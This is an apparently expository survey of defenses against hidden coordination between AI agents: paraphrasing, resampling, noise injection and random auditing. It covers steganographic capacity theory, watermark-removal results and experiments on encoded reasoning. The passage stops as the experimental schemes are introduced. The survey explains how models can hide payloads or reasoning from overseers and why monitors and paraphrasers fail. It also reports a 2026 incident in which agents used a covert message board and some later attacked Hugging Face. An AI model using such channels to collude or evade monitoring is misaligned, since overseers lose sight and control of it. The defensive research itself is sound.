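# Randomized perturbation of model outputs as a defense against hidden coordination

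## Hidden coordination between AI models and four ways to disturb it

Hidden coordination means two or more AI models acting together in ways their overseers cannot see or read. It has become a practical concern because companies now run language models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks and write to one another while they negotiate, trade or divide up work. An overseer who suspects trouble will look at those messages first, but a message can serve its official purpose and also carry hidden information. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system together, and that their exchanges may look benign even to someone who sees all of them.

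One family of defenses tries to disrupt hidden coordination without first finding the hidden content. The overseer randomly alters messages before they arrive, hoping to remove the hidden content while preserving the honest content. A separate model can rewrite each message in other words (paraphrasing). The overseer can also discard a message and have the model generate another (resampling), or add random changes to a message's content, length or timing (noise injection). In random auditing, which belongs to the same family, the overseer leaves the messages unchanged but closely inspects a randomly chosen share of them, and the sender cannot know which. The ideas behind these defenses predate language models.

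### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence if he finds a cipher, so they must hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography, and the hidden information is called the payload. Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* adds an assumption from ordinary cryptography to this story. The warden knows the general method, so the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key.

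Simmons was considering a real case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report information such as the number of missiles without revealing their location, but each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later quantified how much a sender could hide. If a channel carries *m* bits of open message and *r* bits that prove the message genuine, the sender can use *l* of those *r* bits for a secret message. The open message is unchanged, and the only loss is a weaker proof of authenticity. This is a covert channel, a route that carries information nobody intended it to carry.

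A passive warden may only read the letters and raise the alarm, while an active warden may also change them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. Anderson recounts that they deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in the post and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the meaning, but the choice of word evidently mattered to the recipient.

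Anderson also worked out when an active warden can block hidden communication completely. The warden must understand the communication at least as well as the prisoners do, and the hidden part must separate cleanly from the open part so that he can replace the hidden part with noise. Often the two parts don't separate cleanly, as in a digital photograph. If the sender can alter a small share of the picture without spoiling it, the warden can alter just as much, but he has to guess which spots matter, while the prisoners know from a secret key. He can then only slow the hidden communication. Most of the argument over perturbing AI model outputs is about which of these two situations applies.

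### From prisoners to models

Unlike Simmons's prisoners, who could have agreed on a key before their arrest, two instances of a language model may never have communicated. They still need a shared convention to read the payload. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), they must settle on a set of possible hidden messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them, all without open discussion.

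Models can coordinate in several ways without first exchanging a secret key. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they tend to favor the same options. Motwani and colleagues asked GPT-4 to coordinate with a copy of itself and found that the two picked the same random integer about half the time. They agreed on a simple encoding scheme in about 56 percent of trials and on a complex one in about 16 percent. Current models are far more capable, so these early figures may understate how well they can coordinate.

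The task can also supply a convention. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were separately asked to match four values with four sentences about the weather. Instances acting as senders and receivers favored the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A history of working together can supply a convention when the task has no such obvious order.

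Three different things are called hidden coordination, and they need different remedies. In the first, one model hides information in a message and another recovers it. The second, encoded reasoning, needs only one model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it as a check. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how a model could store an intermediate result in its choice between phrasings that a reader would find equally good, then use that result later in its reasoning. A shared convention is much easier to establish in this case because the same model encodes and decodes the information.

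Tacit coordination involves no messages. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people do much better because they converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Economists call such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this sort. The models often matched or beat human players, but they fell clearly behind on one of the two main question sets, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, and longer reasoning did not help. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes a related case, in which sellers' rewards align and their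 messages stay neutral. Rewriting messages cannot disrupt either kind of coordination.

Why would a model do any of this? Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocuous. Their account of the motive needs no wish to deceive. Write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* measures success at the main goal (the value of a portfolio, for instance) and *h* measures respect for the conditions attached to it (no fraud). Now compare regular behavior, open collusion and secret collusion:

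- Collusion of either sort raises *g* by the same amount.
- Open collusion lowers *h*, because the overseer sees it and punishes it. Secret collusion leaves *h* where it was.

Secret collusion therefore scores highest, and training that rewards *J* encourages it. Motwani and colleagues add that regular behavior scores higher than open collusion, but this follows from the two conditions only if the penalty also outweighs the gain. The more important assumption is that secret colluders are never penalized. Rewriting messages targets the gain in *g*, since colluders don't benefit from a payload that doesn't arrive. Auditing targets their exemption from the penalty in *h*.

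### Two bits in four summaries

Dineen and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a very simple experiment. A sender and a receiver both have the same public inspection report, and the sender also sees one of four possible secret values. The sender picks one of four summaries, all faithful to the report, and the receiver guesses the value. Both then learn whether the guess was right. They start with no codebook, and any of the 24 ways of pairing values with summaries would work if both agents used it. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents guessed correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for chance.

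A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely values takes two such answers, so a free choice among four summaries can carry two bits (log₂ 4 = 2), and a choice among eight can carry three. Agents send many messages, so even two bits per message can add up. A 128-bit encryption key would take 64 messages.

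Entropy extends the count to choices that are not equally likely. If the options have probabilities *p*, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. Suppose an honest writer would use one of the four summaries 70 percent of the time and each of the other three 10 percent. To look honest, a sender has to keep to those proportions, which lowers the entropy of its choice from 2 bits to about 1.36. A sender that always has to use the same summary conveys no information through its choice. Entropy is therefore an upper limit on the payload. The capacity of a channel, the most information it can carry reliably per message, can be well below that limit once somebody interferes.

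### Four ways to disturb the choice

For example, an inspector might report that a pump is in good condition and a valve is worn. The four summaries combine two orders (pump first or valve first) with two wordings ("worn" or "showing wear").

**Paraphrasing.** A separate model rewrites whichever summary the sender chose. Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one that keeps the meaning, depends on the original only through that meaning and has no access to the secret. Such a paraphraser treats "worn" and "showing wear" alike, which removes the bit carried by that word choice. But if putting the valve first signals that it is the urgent matter, the order is part of the meaning, and a faithful paraphraser will keep both the order and the second bit. Motwani and colleagues prove more generally that after ideal paraphrasing, the hidden channel can still carry up to the entropy of the sender's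 choice of what to say. The defense also assumes that the rewriter is trustworthy. Roger and Greenblatt recommend a model too weak to decode the hidden content, because one that can decode it might pass it on.

**Resampling.** The overseer discards the summary and draws another. If the new one comes from a model that has the report but not the secret value, it can't depend on the secret, so both bits disappear, including the one encoded in the order. Paraphrasing can't guarantee this. The second model needs all the information that the message should legitimately convey. This is easy to provide when the report is public, but the method fails when the sender was supposed to pass on something only it had found. Resampling from the same sender is much weaker, because a sender that still has the secret and follows its convention will pick the same summary again. It helps mainly against signals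 that the sender uses only occasionally.

**Noise injection.** Suppose the overseer, with probability *q*, replaces the chosen summary with one picked at random from the four. A receiver that knows the code perfectly is then right with probability 1 − ¾*q*. Its accuracy is 70 percent at *q* = 0.4 and falls to 25 percent, the rate for blind guessing, only at *q* = 1. Noise below that level makes the channel slower and less reliable but doesn't close it, as Anderson observed of the warden and the photograph, because a patient sender can repeat the message. The noise does no harm in this example because the four summaries are equally good, but real messages contain numbers, names and instructions that a random change can ruin. The overseer must also disturb the feature that carries the signal, since randomizing the wording doesn't affect a signal in the timing.

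**Random auditing.** The summaries and both bits arrive unchanged, but the sender can no longer be sure that nobody will look. If the overseer audits 5 percent of messages, a sender that needs 64 of them to pass on its key has a 96 percent chance of having at least one audited. The auditor would find a true summary of an inspection report, however, and Denamganaï points out that no monitor that reads only the messages can beat chance against a secure code. The auditor needs further evidence, such as a comparison of the secret values with the sender's choices over many rounds, or a replay with an uninvolved model in the receiver's place. Auditing whole conversations should therefore reveal more than auditing scattered messages. Deterrence also requires that a penalty can change what the sender does. Motwani and colleagues expect it to work only if agents know that they will be penalized if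 detected.

### What to measure

Roger and Greenblatt describe a test that fits most of these defenses. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. The defender rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. A judge scores the answer before and after the rewrite. The test measures how much of the string the decoder recovers, in bits or as accuracy above chance, and how much task performance the rewrite preserves. Both measures are needed because a defender could block the string completely by deleting every answer.

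How much of the payload is recovered depends on the receiver, so Dineen and colleagues separate the accuracy a particular receiver reaches from the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows exactly how the sender chooses. The ideal receiver's accuracy is always at least as high. When the actual receiver does badly and the ideal one would do well, the information is still in the messages, and a better receiver, or the same one after more practice, could recover it. Testing a defense against a single weak decoder can therefore make the defense look stronger than it is.

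The third measure is how much these results change once the sender adapts. Roger and Greenblatt reason that a developer would train the paraphraser after fixing the weights of the model it guards, so they leave out encoding schemes that exploit the paraphraser's particular weaknesses. An adaptive sender reverses that order by changing its signals in response to the defense. For example, it might start to signal through its choice of facts instead of its wording. A model that keeps learning from feedback could make such a change without anyone having planned it.

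### A message board in the open

The largest known case of unsanctioned coordination between AI agents involved very little hiding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 with agents it meant to keep apart. The agents shared a service for installing software and found they could leave text there for one another. One asked for help with its task, and others answered. Three outside investigators later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those 700 were looking for information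 about the program they believed would grade their work.

The board was a covert channel in the strict sense, since a software store is not supposed to carry conversation. It was not steganography, because the agents wrote their messages in clipped but readable English, as directory names. They also sent files in encoded fragments to fit them through the channel. Late in the episode, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which proved who was writing but did not hide what they wrote.

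Paraphrasing would have achieved almost nothing here, because the messages conveyed only their plain meaning, and a reworded request for help is still a request for help. It would also have broken the signatures on the 429 signed messages, which were under one percent of the readable traffic, and any agent that checked a signature would have known that somebody had interfered. Simmons's prisoners wanted authentication for much the same reason, because they expected the warden to forge letters.

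The incident also shows that all four defenses assume the overseer knows which channel the agents are using, since it can rewrite, replace, blur or sample only the messages that pass through a channel it knows about. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. The company's monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

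## Theory: how much hidden information survives rewriting, resampling and noise

When the overseer knows the channel and can alter the messages sent through it, information theory gives limits on how much hidden information a defense can remove and how much a sender can still get through. Both limits depend on the choices available to the sender, including those that change a message's meaning and those that change only its wording.

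### Meaning and wording

Call the text of a message *Y* and its meaning *M*. Anyone who has the text can work out the meaning, so the entropy of the text splits exactly into two parts:

*H*(*Y*) = *H*(*M*) + *H*(*Y*|*M*)

*H*(*M*) is the entropy of what the sender chooses to say, and *H*(*Y*|*M*) is the entropy of how it words a given meaning. Suppose an inspection produced ten equally important findings and the summary has room for three. The sender can pick the three in 120 ways, which gives 6.9 bits (log₂ 120). If it can word each selection in 16 equally natural ways, the wording adds 4 bits, for a total of 10.9.

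An ideal paraphraser removes the 4 bits in the wording and leaves the 6.9 bits in the meaning. The payload influences the text, the text determines the meaning, and the paraphraser writes a new text from the meaning alone. No step in this chain can add information about the payload, and the paraphraser keeps the meaning, so the new text reveals exactly as much about the payload as the meaning did. The sender now needs 19 summaries instead of 12 to pass on a 128-bit key.

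An overseer can build an ideal paraphraser for some kinds of message. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a regime that issues everyone's encryption keys and keeps copies. Encryption mixes random numbers into each message, and two dissidents could hide a payload in the choice of those numbers. The regime can decrypt every message, encrypt it again with fresh random numbers and send it on. This removes the payload, and the recipient still gets the same plaintext.

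Ordinary prose has no such clean boundary, so the overseer has to decide which texts count as having the same meaning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) calculates hiding capacity when texts are grouped into classes by meaning. The capacity equals the classical one if each class holds a single text, and falls if many texts share a class. An overseer who treats "pump first" and "valve first" as equivalent therefore removes more of the payload, but also removes the hint that the valve is urgent.

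Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They point out that a lossless paraphraser, by definition, preserves any signal carried in the meaning. They also tried a more aggressive paraphraser on summaries of people's finances, which another model used to decide whether to accept or reject each person. The rewritten summaries were vague and left out details such as high expenses and negative cash flow, which pushed the deciding model toward acceptance. Accuracy fell even on summaries that contained no hidden message.

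The boundary also depends on what the paraphraser can rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. Another prime would work as well, so the choice of prime could hide information, but a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another and have to copy the original. The same applies to the order of two function calls when the paraphraser can't tell whether swapping them would break the program. In practice, the paraphraser keeps such choices as if they were part of the meaning.

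Ordinary answers contain a lot of entropy. Roger and Greenblatt measured an average of 783 bits in answers of about 1,270 characters that a small Llama 2 model gave to general requests, and 521 bits in answers of about 810 characters to math questions. Both come to roughly 0.6 bits per character. These figures estimate *H*(*Y*), the upper limit for a hidden payload. They are far above the few bits per kilobyte that survived paraphrasing in Roger and Greenblatt's own encoding schemes, but they don't show how the entropy divides between meaning and wording. The entropy is also unevenly spread. Perry and colleagues note that after "At the museum I saw a Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certain to be "Rex", which leaves a sender almost no choice.

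### Three kinds of resampling

Resampling can remove information carried by a message's meaning, which a faithful paraphraser must preserve. How much it removes depends on whether the source of the new message still has the secret and still follows the sender's convention.

If the overseer asks the same model again with the same context, each new message comes from the same probability distribution as the first and carries, on average, as much of the payload. A sender that signals in one draft out of ten will also signal in one redraw out of ten. Resampling helps only if the overseer chooses which drafts to replace. If a monitor recognizes every draft that carries the signal and the overseer redraws each of those once, the signal gets through in one message out of a hundred. Resampling preserves the honest content because the model still has the full context, and the main drawback is the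 extra computation.

Removing the secret from the context before resampling removes the payload from both the meaning and the wording of the output, but it also removes anything the sender legitimately learned from the withheld material. The overseer has to find every copy of the secret, because the model's notes or earlier messages may still reveal it. In Denamganaï's simulated market, one seller used a private code to tell another what to do with its price, and the second seller's notes mentioned the code in all 40 turns sampled for the test. An overseer who deleted only the original instruction would have missed those mentions. Because the weights haven't changed, the model may also still follow the shared convention when it writes about whatever is left in its context.

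Ideally, an independent model has no part in the convention. The overseer can then safely give it the facts the message must convey, even sensitive ones, as long as the overseer picks them. If the sender picks them, it can hide information in its choice of facts. Independence is also a matter of degree. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to converge on the same options.

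Using an independent model loses whatever the original model did better. Roger and Greenblatt measured this on math questions that GPT-4 had answered with written reasoning. When the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased that reasoning, the paraphrase kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. When GPT-3.5 wrote new reasoning from scratch, the result was worse, even if it saw GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The hint could itself carry up to 2.3 bits of hidden information (log₂ 5), because each question had five options.

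### Noise reaches zero only at 50 percent

Where the overseer can't afford to replace a message, it can still disturb it. The standard model for this is the binary symmetric channel. The sender transmits a string of zeros and ones ("worn" might stand for zero and "showing wear" for one), and the channel flips each symbol independently with probability *p*. Its capacity, in bits per symbol, is

*C* = 1 − *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

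Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of the flip, in bits. Because the receiver doesn't know which symbols the noise changed, the most each symbol can carry on average falls from one bit to 1 − *h*(*p*) bits.

| Symbols flipped | Capacity in bits per symbol | Symbols per bit of payload | Symbols for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 2 | about 256 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5 | about 680 |
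| 40% | 0.03 | 34 | about 4,400 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 | about 17,700 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 3,500 | about 444,000 |
| 50% | 0 | – | impossible |

At 50 percent, a received "worn" is equally likely whichever word the sender chose, so it is no evidence of the choice. At any lower rate it is some evidence, and the receiver can combine evidence from many symbols. If the sender repeats one symbol 101 times through a channel that flips 40 percent of them, a majority vote recovers the symbol about 98 percent of the time. Repetition is inefficient, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that better codes can get arbitrarily close to the channel's capacity with arbitrarily few errors, given long enough messages. The figure of 34 symbols per bit comes from that limit.

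Flipping symbols at random removes all the hidden information only if the flip rate is exactly 50 percent. An overseer who flipped 90 percent of the symbols would do no better than one who flipped 10 percent, because the receiver could reverse every symbol and be left with 10 percent errors. Near 50 percent, capacity is roughly 2.9 × (½ − *p*)², where *p* is the flip rate, so halving the distance from 50 percent cuts capacity to about a quarter.

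Flipping half the symbols at random has the same effect as replacing every symbol with a coin toss, because the toss matches the sender's choice half the time. Replacing four symbols out of five this way flips 40 percent. Noise therefore closes the channel completely only when it removes all trace of the sender's choice, which is the same as resampling. When the two words are interchangeable, it is simpler for the overseer to always write "worn", which removes the bit without any randomness. Random noise makes more sense for features that the overseer can't standardize or can disturb only some of the time.

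Even 0.03 bits per choice adds up when a message offers many choices. An answer with 100 two-way choices would still carry almost 3 bits after 40 percent flips, so 45 such answers would be enough for a 128-bit key. The formula assumes that the flips are independent, but a paraphraser that prefers one synonym will tend to use it throughout. Its changes therefore come in clusters, and the sender may lose some features entirely while others survive intact.

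### From decoding accuracy to bits

Experiments usually report how often a receiver recovers the payload, which isn't yet a capacity. Roger and Greenblatt convert one into the other. If a receiver recovers an *n*-bit message perfectly with frequency *f*, they estimate the capacity as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

The message starts with *n* bits of entropy, and the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The last term assumes that a failed decoding is equally likely to give any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages. When *n* is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *h*(*p*), where *p* is the error rate. For long messages, it is close to *f* × *n*, so a 1,000-bit message that arrives intact a tenth of the time counts as about 100 bits.

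Converting accuracy to bits can make a loss look larger. Dineen and colleagues let pairs of agents establish a code for four secret values, then paraphrased the final messages. The receivers' accuracy fell from 98.8 percent to 45 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so more than a quarter of the advantage over chance survived. With *n* = 2, however, the estimated information per message fell from 1.89 bits to 0.14, a loss of 93 percent. Sending the 128-bit key would take about 68 messages without paraphrasing and about 945 with it.

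That second figure may make the defense look more effective than it is. Roger and Greenblatt warn that their formula underestimates capacity because it treats every failure as complete scrambling. If, in the pump and valve example, a paraphraser destroys the bit in the wording but preserves the one in the order, the receiver always gets the order right and has to guess the wording, so it recovers the whole two-bit message half the time. For *f* = 0.5 the formula gives 0.21 bits, but the true figure is 1 bit, because the receiver's errors always fall on the one wrong message with the right order. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other approximations on their own data and got similar results. Where part of a code survives intact, though, an experimenter should look at which errors the receiver makes as well as how many.

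### Messages that survive and marks that wear away

Capacity is the rate that the best possible code could achieve, but such a code may not pass for ordinary text. Two groups of theorems address this problem, and their conclusions at first seem to conflict.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, prove that a language model's text can hide a message that survives random flips at any fixed rate below one half, the same threshold at which the capacity of the binary symmetric channel reaches zero. (They treat text as a string of bits.) The payload can take up a fixed share of the text, and no efficient observer without the key can tell the text from the model's normal output. They also prove that a simple mark, which only identifies the text, can survive the random deletion of any fixed share of it, if the text has few repeated words. The results depend on these assumptions:

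- The receiver has a key that the overseer lacks.
- Certain mathematical problems are hard for computers. The main one, learning parity with noise, amounts to recovering a hidden pattern from equations of which some are wrong.
- The text has enough entropy.
- The rate of errors stays below a fixed limit, and the errors don't depend on the key.

The last assumption is easy to violate by accident. Christ and Gunn had to repair an earlier version of their own proof because, in a long text, the errors in one passage could depend on the key through the passages before it. Paraphrasing also strains this assumption more than the others, since a rewriter may replace most of the words in one pass, with no guarantee that the errors stay below the limit. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against light noise injection as a defense, but much weaker evidence about thorough rewriting.

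Perry and colleagues define two limits on editing that are closer to what a censor or overseer would do. Under the local limit, the overseer may edit the text freely but must leave a given share of its short word sequences intact. Under the semantic limit, it may rewrite everything as long as the new text stays close to the old one in an embedding space, where a model represents texts as points and puts similar meanings near each other. They prove that a payload can survive in the wording under the local limit and in the meaning under the semantic limit. The local guarantee is weak because it ensures reliable recovery only as the share of intact sequences approaches 100 percent. The semantic guarantee assumes that the sender and receiver share a way of classifying meanings that gives the same result after any permitted rewrite.

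In their measurements, real systems fell short of that assumption. Two classifiers gave the same verdict before and after paraphrasing for 88 and 92 percent of messages, and for only 77 and 84 percent in a test with longer samples. Even so, the payload in the meaning survived undamaged when a model paraphrased up to half of the text, while the payload in the wording began to fail once paraphrasing touched more than about 5 percent. The wording payload also needed nearly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to carry three bits in one of their calculations. The tests used only 20 texts for the meaning payload and 12 for the wording payload, but the pattern is what the split between *H*(*M*) and *H*(*Y*|*M*) predicts.

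The opposite result comes from research on watermarks, statistical signals that a company plants in a model's output so it can recognize the text later. A watermark is a special case of steganography in which the payload may be only "this model wrote it". *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an editor can erase any such mark without knowing the key or even the method. The editor makes a small random change, keeps it if the text is still as good an answer as before, and repeats. After enough changes, the chance of reaching any particular text no longer depends on the starting text or the key. A detector can then flag the result only by accident, which will seldom happen because a useful detector must have a low rate of false alarms.

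The proof assumes an editor that can judge quality and whose changes preserve it at least some of the time. It also assumes that a path of acceptable changes connects every good answer to every other, and that these paths are short enough for the editor to cover in reasonable time. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 10 percent and half of the changes preserve quality, the basic theorem gives the editor a 45 percent chance of success. Stronger assumptions about the paths raise this to close to 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three watermarks in text from a small Llama 2 model. The average detection scores started between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level expected for unmarked text, and all three fell below the usual threshold of 1.645. GPT-4, acting as judge, found only a slight loss of quality.

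The two groups of theorems are compatible because they place different limits on the editor. Christ and Gunn limit the share of errors, and Perry and colleagues limit how much of the text or its meaning may change. Zhang and colleagues allow any number of changes as long as the answer stays as good, even if it ends up saying something else. In their example, a student who wants to remove the watermark from an essay can replace it with any other essay that would get the same grade. Their result doesn't cover watermarks that have to resist only limited editing, which they accept may be possible. In terms of entropy, their editor gradually replaces the meaning as well as the wording, which makes the method a slow form of resampling.

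An overseer of agents needs edits to preserve the facts as well as the quality of a text. A teacher may accept any good essay, but an agent that needs to know which valve is worn can't use an equally well-written report about a different valve. If the overseer counts only faithful texts as good, the theorem still applies, but the editor can move only among different wordings of the same facts, and the information in *H*(*M*) remains. Some questions, such as a set of equations with one solution in a prescribed format, have only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues note that no editor can vary such an answer, and that nobody could have watermarked it either.

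Erasure can be slow even where any good answer will do. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the theorem's assumptions with several kinds of edit, from up to 1,000 single-word changes to as many as 100 rewrites of a whole document. They then gave language models an edited text and two possible originals. In all 4,555 tests, one of the models identified the correct original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77 percent against human ratings. The edits removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases, or about 10 percent when counting only those where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

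Traceability is a strict test, since an edited story may be recognizable by its plot long after a hidden payload in its wording has gone, so the low removal rates are more informative. However, they come from older and weaker models, and Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that someone with a model as strong as the original could trivially remove the mark by ignoring the marked text and asking for a fresh answer. Research on watermarks excludes that case because it would make the attacker's task pointless, but an overseer with a trusted model of similar strength could do this.

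### When one bit is enough

These results all measure hidden information in bits. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting the number of bits need not limit harm, which is what an overseer cares about. It starts from the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which does some work and produces a bill. The program's owner sees the bill but must not learn the data. The problem is how to guarantee this when the program could hide some of the data in the exact amount it charges.

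If every amount from $100.00 to $109.99 looks plausible, the program can choose among 1,000 amounts, so the bill can carry almost 10 bits. Rounding down to whole dollars leaves ten amounts, or 3.3 bits. Lampson advised reducing capacity like this wherever nobody can close the channel. Sometimes the customer can close it by calculating the bill herself and letting the owner accept or reject it. That is resampling from an independent source, and it has no drawback if she knows how to calculate the price.

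If she doesn't, the owner can learn at most the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit but denies that it determines how much damage the owner can do. The owner may want to know only whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and the rounded bill can carry that one bit. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent that understands the situation has a reason to leak that bit rather than any other. If the agent and the owner both see creditworthiness as the obvious thing to report, they don't need to use any capacity to agree on what the bit refers to.

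He concludes that a limit on bits supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic, meaning that it doesn't choose what to leak by its consequences.
- Sender and receiver lack the shared expectations they would need to single out a harmful fact without discussing it.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could single out.

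Suppose the owner gains 100 by acting against a customer who is a bad risk and loses 100 by acting against a good one, and that half of all customers are bad risks. Acting blindly gains nothing on average. With a reliable one-bit signal about each customer, the owner acts in half the cases and is always right, for an average gain of 50 per customer. Now suppose the overseer flips 40 percent of symbols. If the sender can send only one symbol, the owner is right 60 percent of the time and the average gain drops to 10. If the sender can repeat the bit in 101 symbols, the owner is right about 98 percent of the time and the average gain is 48. The noise prevents most of the harm when the sender has one symbol but almost none when it has 101. To defend against a one-bit secret, the overseer therefore has to limit how many symbols the sender can use before the damage is done, as well as the capacity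 of each.

The same example suggests that the third condition is too lenient. A single symbol with a 40 percent chance of a flip carries 0.03 bits, far less than the one bit of entropy in the question, yet the owner still gains 10. With too little capacity, the receiver can't learn the answer reliably but can still make a profitable guess. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter and safer requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

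Reducing capacity works as Lampson hoped when the harm requires leaking many bits. An owner who needs a full record of 10,000 bits would have to receive about 344,000 symbols if noise flipped 40 percent of them. Schroeder de Witt grants this. Noise therefore offers real protection for a large database or a model's weights, but much less for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no signal to start selling.

The second condition is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Aharon and colleagues found weaker results on culture-dependent questions, so two agents might agree that a credit rating matters but fail to agree on something more obscure. But agents can also learn a convention from experience, as Dineen and colleagues' agents did. An overseer would find it hard to prove that two capable models share no expectation about any harmful fact.

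Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that the argument only describes data compression, with common knowledge as the codebook, but replies that what matters is who decides which information to keep. A second objection is that security researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker, in a field called quantitative information flow. He answers that those researchers fix the attacker's goals in advance, whereas the agents here can pick whichever fact does the most damage. This reply is weaker, because an analyst could simply assume the worst possible goal. His point is strongest against treating a number of bits as a measure of safety.

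He is also pessimistic about stronger overseers. He thinks better models help colluding agents directly, but help an overseer mainly to monitor, probe and reduce capacity, measures whose link to harm is in doubt. This argument leaves out resampling. A trusted model that can write the message itself closes the channel, as the customer does when she calculates her own bill, and more capable models will be able to do this for more kinds of message. In his survey of secure steganography, he also finds no scheme with a general guarantee against an overseer who actively alters the messages, although he notes that senders could get around some of the damage by resending corrupted messages.

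When nobody can close the channel, the overseer can limit what the receiver is able to do. One bit can only select among actions already open to the receiver. If the owner's agent has no authority to call in a loan, it can't do so, however clearly the bill identifies a bad risk. Schroeder de Witt likewise concludes that designers may have to limit the harm coordinated agents can do, even where they can't stop the agents from communicating.

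## Laboratory tests of paraphrasing against fixed encoding schemes

An ideal paraphraser removes any message hidden in a text's wording but not one hidden in its meaning. How much gets past a real paraphraser has to be measured, and the usual starting point is the tests that Roger and Greenblatt ran in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their encoding schemes were fixed, meaning that the sender and receiver agreed on a method beforehand and did not change it in response to the defense. Researchers who study watermarks have since run many similar tests because they want the hidden signal to survive paraphrasing.

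### One hidden step of reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt first checked whether encoded reasoning could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 to give political answers that each user would agree with. The user's biography gave a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year before it could guess the user's politics. Models trained to answer directly matched the user's views 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Models trained to encode the election year in their choice of opening sentence, which read like harmless filler, reached 80 percent.

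Control models that opened with the same sentences, picked at random, did no better than models that answered directly, so the gain came from the stored information. The models had to be taught the scheme with 2,000 worked examples, and even then two of the six training runs failed to use it accurately. Roger and Greenblatt also cite earlier evidence that models' answers to math and logic problems hardly depended on the exact phrasing of their reasoning, so models of that time were probably not hiding anything in it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had no natural signals to test a defense on and had to build their own.

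### Encode, rewrite, decode, score

Each trial had four steps: hiding a random string in an answer, rewriting the answer, trying to recover the string, and judging the answer's quality before and after rewriting. The decoder saw both the question and the rewritten answer. GPT-4 judged quality, and the score was the percentage of answers it preferred to a reference answer from an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers also scored answers with nothing hidden in them, because a scheme that makes answers noticeably worse would probably not survive a model's training.

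The researchers could use any encoder and decoder programs they knew how to write, with unlimited calls to language models. If no model can hide information better than such a program, the amount of information that survives paraphrasing is an upper bound on how much a model could transmit.

The researchers used 256 general requests from AlpacaEval, many of which leave the writer a lot of choice, and 254 multiple-choice math problems from AQUA-RAT. For the math problems, the judge assessed only the quality of the written reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was right, since any paraphraser can copy the letter of the answer.

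They built six schemes, two of which adapted existing watermarks:

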